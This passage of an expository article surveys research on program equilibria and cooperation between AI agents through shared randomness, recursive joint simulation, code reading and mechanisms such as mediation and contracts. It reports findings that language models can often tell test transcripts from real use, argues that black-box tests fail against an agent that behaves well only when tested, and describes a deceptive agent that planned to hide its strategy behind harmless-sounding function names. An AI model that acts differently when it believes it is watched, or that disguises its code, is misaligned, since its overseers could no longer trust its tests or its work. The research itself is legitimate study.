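If each program has only its own random numbers, it can still run the same algorithm by passing those numbers to the programs it simulates. Each program then simulates an internally consistent repeated game, but the games differ between programs, and full cooperation among the pirates is no longer an equilibrium.

Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that checks the random number just after the one that ended its count, and defects if that number is below 3/4. Shortening the sequence never removes this number, so in pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1's program defects either at every step or at none. Pirate 2 therefore sees a defection with probability at most 3/4, however many rounds the simulations cover. The same is true of pirate 3, whose numbers are independent of pirate 2's. Neither pirate learns anything about whether pirate 1 will defect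 in the real game.

Suppose the others hire lawyers when they see a defection. Both do so with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, or 13 on average. Her expected payoff is at least

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they punish by defecting, she gets 14 in the three quarters of cases where she defects and 10 in the one case in 64 where all three cooperate, for a total of 10.5 + 10/64 = 10 21/32. Cooperating would have earned her 10, so both punishments fail, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments is no better. She has to defect often for this to work. If she defected only one time in ten, she would usually be cooperating when the punishers defected, which would earn her nothing.

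The trick would fail with shared randomness, because pirates 2 and 3 would both see a defection exactly when she really defects. Without shared randomness, if a player deviates with probability *q*, each opponent notices with probability at most *q*, independently of the others. This independence is a serious weakness when a punishment needs two people, as it does with lawyers.

### Which agreements survive

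Cooper and colleagues turn this into a nearly exact test. Let *s* be the agreed strategies and *v*ᵢ the payoff they give player *i*. The player may deviate with any probability *q* to any other strategy *s*′ᵢ. Each other player *j* then keeps to the agreement with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise plays a punishment *S*′ⱼ, which can depend on the action they observed. For the agreement to be an equilibrium, there must be punishments that make every such deviation unprofitable when all these choices are independent. In symbols, for every *q* and *s*′ᵢ,

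*u*ᵢ((1 − *q*)*s*ᵢ + *q* *s*′ᵢ, (1 − *q*)*s*ⱼ + *q* *S*′ⱼ for each *j* ≠ *i*) ≤ *v*ᵢ.

This condition is necessary. It becomes sufficient if the inequality still holds after adding *λq* to the left side, for some positive *λ*. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, but the proof requires a plus.) Under this stronger condition, deviating must lower the player's payoff at least in proportion to how often they deviate. The two conditions differ only in borderline cases, such as when the best deviation leaves the player's payoff unchanged.

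Even with two players, these programs can do more than the ones in Oesterheld's original paper, which react only to the opponent's last action. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or returns $2 and keeps $4. The players might agree that player 1 always sends the money and player 2 alternates between the two options, so that each gets about $3 on average. A program that reacts only to the last action can't punish player 2 for returning $2 out of turn without also punishing the $2 returns they agreed on, but a program that sees the time steps can tell them apart.

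The full folk theorem also returns for games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The expected value of such a sum depends only on how likely each action is, so it doesn't matter whether the punishers act at the same time. The referee's game is of this kind. The referee fines whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, each of the others notices with probability at least *q*(1 − *ε*), and player 2's net gain is at most

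5*q* − 6*q*(1 − *ε*),

which is negative for any *ε* below 1/6.

### Other ways of simulating

The pirates' failure could be a fault of this particular algorithm, so Cooper and colleagues consider all "simulationist" programs, which use the other programs only by running them. A simulationist program may run an opponent against the submitted programs or against other simulationist programs, but not against a program that compares texts, because the opponent's response could indirectly reveal how its code is written.

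Some simulationist programs do achieve more. In another trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it, and player 2 again receives double. A fair player 2 returns $4 and keeps $2, and a greedy one keeps all $6. If player 1 notices greed and keeps the money, player 2 gets nothing. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability *q* and player 1's grounded program notices with the same probability. Player 2 expects

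(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*),

which is $2.25 at *q* = 1/4, more than the $2 from being fair. If player 1 instead simulates player 2 twice with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations are fair, the first factor becomes (1 − *q*)². Player 2 then expects about $1.69 at *q* = 1/4 and less than $2 for any *q* above zero. Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and simulates nobody, so there is no chain to worry about. If both players had to check each other, independent double simulations would bring back the branching process.

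No such solution is available to the pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider any set of simulationist programs without shared randomness and define a program's time step as the depth of its nested simulations. A player can submit a program that behaves as agreed up to some depth and deviates beyond it. Another program can detect this only if its own simulations go at least one level deeper. They prove that in an equilibrium, no such deviation can be profitable, even if the other players could see exactly what the deviator would do at every earlier step. The theorem excludes programs that punish others by running forever.

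For the pirates, let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects at that depth or beyond. If the others punish by defecting, she still gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to use lawyers, and both must notice her defection. Even if pirate 3 always noticed, pirate 2 would have to notice with probability at least 3/4 to make her defection unprofitable, so his program must reach depth *t* + 1 at least that often. But he could then defect at depth *t* + 1 or beyond, and by the same argument pirate 1's program would have to reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which is impossible because *t* was the greatest such depth.

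Full cooperation gives every pirate more than their minimax payoff, so Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain it, but simulationist programs can't sustain it without shared randomness. Players who give up text comparison because it is brittle therefore lose some agreements, unless they share a source of random numbers.

Nobody has worked out exactly which agreements simulationist programs can sustain in this setting. The theorem gives a necessary condition, but Cooper and colleagues don't know how close it is to being sufficient. For two players, the condition allows every agreement that gives both players more than their minimax payoff, as long as any other pair of strategies, or any pair of small separate deviations, would leave someone worse off. It is an open question whether simulationist programs can sustain all of these agreements.

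Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might do better by taking several samples at each earlier step and letting the players' time steps follow different distributions. They illustrate the second idea with a government tempted by dictatorship and 99 citizens tempted to evade taxes. To discourage rare evasion, the government's program must sometimes look deeper than the citizens' programs. But only a revolt by all 99 citizens brings down the government, so the citizens' programs must usually look deeper than the government's to discourage dictatorship. The standard rule, which stops with a fixed probability at each step, can't meet both requirements. Other distributions pass the theorem's test, but nobody has built programs that use them successfully.

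Duclaux and colleagues chose proof-based programs because naive mutual simulation can go on forever. Time steps already solve that problem for players who adopt them, so it alone is a weak reason to prefer proofs. Proofs and simulation may also work together. Oesterheld told AXRP he was fairly sure that proof-based programs with shared randomness could achieve the full folk theorem, probably by borrowing from the grounded programs, but no one had published a proof.

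## Can AI agents use shared simulation, or each other's code, to cooperate?

Shared randomness lets programs that simulate each other separately see the same simulated rounds. Players could also see the same rounds by watching a single simulation of their game together, which Kovarik and colleagues call recursive joint simulation. A device takes the agents' code, simulates their interaction and shows everyone the result before they act. In this model the players are the agents, who choose rationally, whereas in a program game the players are the people who submit the programs.

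### Watching a simulation together

A single simulation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents watch copies of themselves play, and the copies have nothing to watch. An agent that has seen a simulation knows that it isn't a copy. Its choice can't affect what the other real agent does, so it defects regardless of what the copies did, and the copies gain nothing by cooperating.

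The recursive version gives the simulated agents the same device. Whenever a group of agents, real or simulated, is about to play, three things happen:

1. With probability *p*, the device simulates the whole situation, including the simulated agents' own device. Otherwise it refuses.
2. The agents see what happened in every simulation nested below them, if there are any.
3. They choose their actions.

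Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs, and even the simulated agents care only about the real outcome. The philosopher Adam Elga had earlier described a case in which someone threatens to torture a simulated agent. Such a threat would therefore not influence these agents.

Suppose the device runs two nested simulations and no more. The agents in the deepest simulation act first, with no earlier round to observe. The agents one level up see that round and act next, and the real agents see both rounds and act last. This matches a three-round repeated game, with the deepest simulation as round one and reality as round three. When the agents act, they don't know whether there is another level above them.

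Kovarik and colleagues prove that this holds in general, for any number of players. Recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability *p*, which means that the same strategies yield the same expected payoffs in both. The proof has two steps:

- The first step compares joint simulation with a repeated game in which only the last round pays. In both, there are exactly *k* + 1 rounds with probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*), and the agents know the same things at each point. The same strategies therefore lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
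- The second step lets every round pay, but multiplies all payoffs by 1 − *p*. Round *k* + 1 takes place with probability *p*ᵏ, so its payoff has a weight of *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*). This is also the probability that it is the last round, so the expected payoffs are the same as before.

The folk theorem for repeated games therefore carries over. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents use grim trigger, defecting only if they have seen a defection in a simulation. An agent that has seen only cooperation and now defects is real with probability 1 − *p*, in which case it gets 5. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so it ends up with 1. Its expected payoff is

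5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p*,

compared with 3 from cooperating. Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation whenever *p* is at least 1/2, the same threshold as in the repeated game. At *p* = 0.99, defecting yields only 1.04.

This calculation assumes that an agent believes it is real with probability 1 − *p*, however many simulations it has seen. Philosophers disagree about what to believe when one may face the same situation several times without remembering it. Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the competing methods give the same answer here, because an agent that is about to act knows how many simulations lie below it, and this number is different at every level. The probability of being *n* levels below reality is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), so at *p* = 0.99 an agent should expect 99 levels above it on average. One method gives a different answer, but it also gives strange answers in ordinary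 games. If a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, a player using this method would think in round one that the chance of a second round is 1/3.

### Limited budgets and unfair deals

No computer can run simulations without limit. Suppose the device can run at most three and continues with probability 0.8 each time until then, so the probabilities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The equivalent repeated game has four rounds with weights of 0.2, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 and 0.8³ = 0.512. (The paper prints one 0.8 too many in the list of probabilities.)

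In the prisoner's dilemma, a known limit like this destroys cooperation, just as a known last round does in a repeated game. Agents that have seen three simulations know they are not being simulated, so they defect, and agents at every lower level then defect too. The folk theorem still applies if the agents are uncertain about the limit. As an example, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for each simulation and may lose patience at any time.

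A folk theorem also permits bad outcomes. One agent could demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect permanently if it refuses. At *p* = 0.99, this exploitation happens in the real game about 10.5% of the time. The exploited agent's average payoff is about 2.7 and the other's is about 3.2, and neither gains by deviating. Other games have equilibria with simulation that are worse for every player than the equilibrium the players would have reached without it.

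Kovarik and colleagues reply that participation is voluntary. A player has to delegate the decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and will presumably delegate only if that improves on the default outcome. This is a good reply to the worry that simulation makes everyone worse off, but it doesn't rule out unfair deals, since a payoff of 2.7 is still much better than the 1 from mutual defection.

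### Can an agent tell a simulation from reality?

If the real agents could recognise reality, they would defect, and the simulations would be pointless. But everything an AI agent perceives arrives as a stream of bits, which someone could in principle make identical in the simulation and in reality. Some people think a simulation could never fool a conscious being, because simulated consciousness isn't real consciousness, but Kovarik and colleagues answer that this is hard to apply to an AI agent, which runs on a computer in either case. Even if some advanced AI could always tell the difference, simpler agents could not. In practice, the approach depends on whether an agent can be capable enough for a task and still simple enough to simulate convincingly.

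AI agents can clearly use shared simulation to cooperate on some tasks. In one example, Alice and Bob would each give generously to a charity if the other did too. They authorise Cecile, whom they both trust, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads a list of the donations made in earlier simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates what the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only the list, so they can't tell which run is real unless her computer has a security flaw.

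Simulating the agents would be much harder if they had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, because Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. Kovarik and colleagues concede that rich environments like this may be very difficult to simulate, and leave the problem to future research.

Language models are already fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compiled 413 transcripts of AI systems in tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript to find out whether they thought it looked like a test. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each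 of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, so later models can probably do better still.

These figures don't settle the matter for joint simulation. The models were asked to judge finished transcripts, and the tests weren't designed to be indistinguishable from real use. Joint simulation can also still work if agents pick up weak hints about whether they are real. With the payoffs above, an agent that expects the others to keep cooperating gains by defecting only if it is more than 50% sure that it is real. At *p* = 0.99 it starts at 1%, so it would need evidence favouring reality by more than 99 to 1. A single detail that every simulation gets wrong could provide that evidence.

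### Partial transparency

The same weakness affects any method of inspecting another player. Duclaux and colleagues study program games with partial transparency, where each program receives some information about its opponent but not necessarily the full code. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. If both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game.

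The proof is that a player in any program equilibrium could switch to a lookalike program that makes the best reply to the opponent's action. The opponent's program would receive the same information as before, so it would act as before. Since no switch is profitable in equilibrium, the player's original action must already have been a best reply. The same is true of the other player, so both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

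Testing an agent as a black box, by giving it inputs and watching what it does, is an example of partial transparency. If the agent behaves well on every test input and badly on all others, the tests can't detect its deviation. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters such deviations only if the agent can't tell the real interaction from a test.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how much transparency cooperation needs in a prisoner's dilemma with eight available programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. A program cooperates if the signal makes it likely enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and the signal reflected how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium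 existed at 0.48. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs become more common, and every population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.48.

The threshold fell to 0.14 when programs required a probability of only 0.5, and cooperation needed full transparency when they required certainty. These numbers depend on the eight programs and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Cooperation between AI agents can also be unwelcome to the people relying on them.

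### Is the code genuine, and what does it reveal?

The simplest way for a player to deviate undetected is to show one program and run another. Any agreement that depends on reading or simulating code therefore requires some assurance that the program shown is the one that will be run. Cecile provides this assurance because she runs the same programs that she simulates. Kovarik and colleagues suggest, as a direction for future work, that cryptography might replace her, but they don't give a design. The players would run the simulation jointly, using a protocol under which nobody learns anything if one of them departs from it.

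Sharing code can also expose private information. If one treats a language model as a program, its code includes its weights, its initial prompt and settings such as how randomly it chooses words. The prompt may contain confidential instructions from the agent's owner. Kovarik and colleagues think that players shouldn't need to share everything, just as you don't need to reveal your bank password to show a partner that you don't plan to betray them. Joint simulation reveals less than open code because the players see only each other's behaviour. But the device that runs the simulation still needs their code, so they must trust whoever operates it.

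### Language models that write and read programs

Most program equilibria in the theoretical literature use short programs that researchers wrote by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write such programs. To test understanding, they first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness.

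They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and at every stage the programs played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code during play. Some agents were told simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to deceive where that was useful.

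The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled how a population changes when successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, but the agents kept adapting to each other when they rewrote their programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules, like tit for tat, that respond to past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models could cooperate in a game played once.

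In the coin game, one deceptive agent did use a form of simulation. It copied its opponent's decision rule from the previous stage, used it to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, and chose the best move. The agent wrote that it planned to hide this look-ahead behind harmless-sounding function names, because the opponent would later read the code. Reading code is less reliable when its author is trying to mislead the reader.

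A smaller experiment addressed the brittleness of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. However, the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on a rule such as tit for tat. Without a comparison that leaves out the code, it's impossible to say how much the similarity mattered.

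Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini as an approximate interpreter of other agents' code. The model reads the opponent's program and writes its own program in response. The system then runs the two programs against each other, and the model revises its program based on the results and any errors. The agents take turns doing this. The method combines reading code with simulation, since the trial runs use the opponent's actual program.

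The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games. In one of them, both players get 11 if they coordinate on the best pair of actions, but each loses 30 for some mismatches. Both players always received the same payoff in these games, so neither was tempted to defect. Results were unstable in a harder task where two agents had to collect food together on a grid. Lin and colleagues present the method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but the finished programs don't read the opponent's code, so they can't punish an opponent who submits a different program. That conditional response makes cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

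### Cooperation without access to code

Researchers at FOCAL and elsewhere have also tested more familiar ways of supporting cooperation, none of which involves simulation or reading code. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual incentives work against the common good. They compared four mechanisms:

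- Under repetition, the same players meet again.
- Under reputation, players meet new partners and see their past behaviour.
- Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator that follows a published rule and takes into account who else has delegated.
- Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from cooperation. The last column shows what happens when the models that earn more become more common.

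| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In the equal mix, Reputation scored 0.321 when players saw only their partner's recent interactions and 0.227 when they also saw the histories of the partner's former partners, perhaps because the extra information confused the players.

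These differences matter for simulation because Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Their theorem therefore doesn't show which mechanisms language models will use well, and neither does the folk theorem for joint simulation. Mediation is probably the closest of the four to Cecile's role, and its success is mildly encouraging for arrangements where agents delegate to a trusted party.

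A related idea is to tell agents how similar they are, in the hope that each will expect the other to choose as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this by giving nine models a similarity score before they played the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but the effect varied greatly by model. Some cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. According to Tewolde, it made little difference whether the scores came from relevant comparisons or random controls. The models were responding to a claim of similarity without good evidence that the other player would act as they did.
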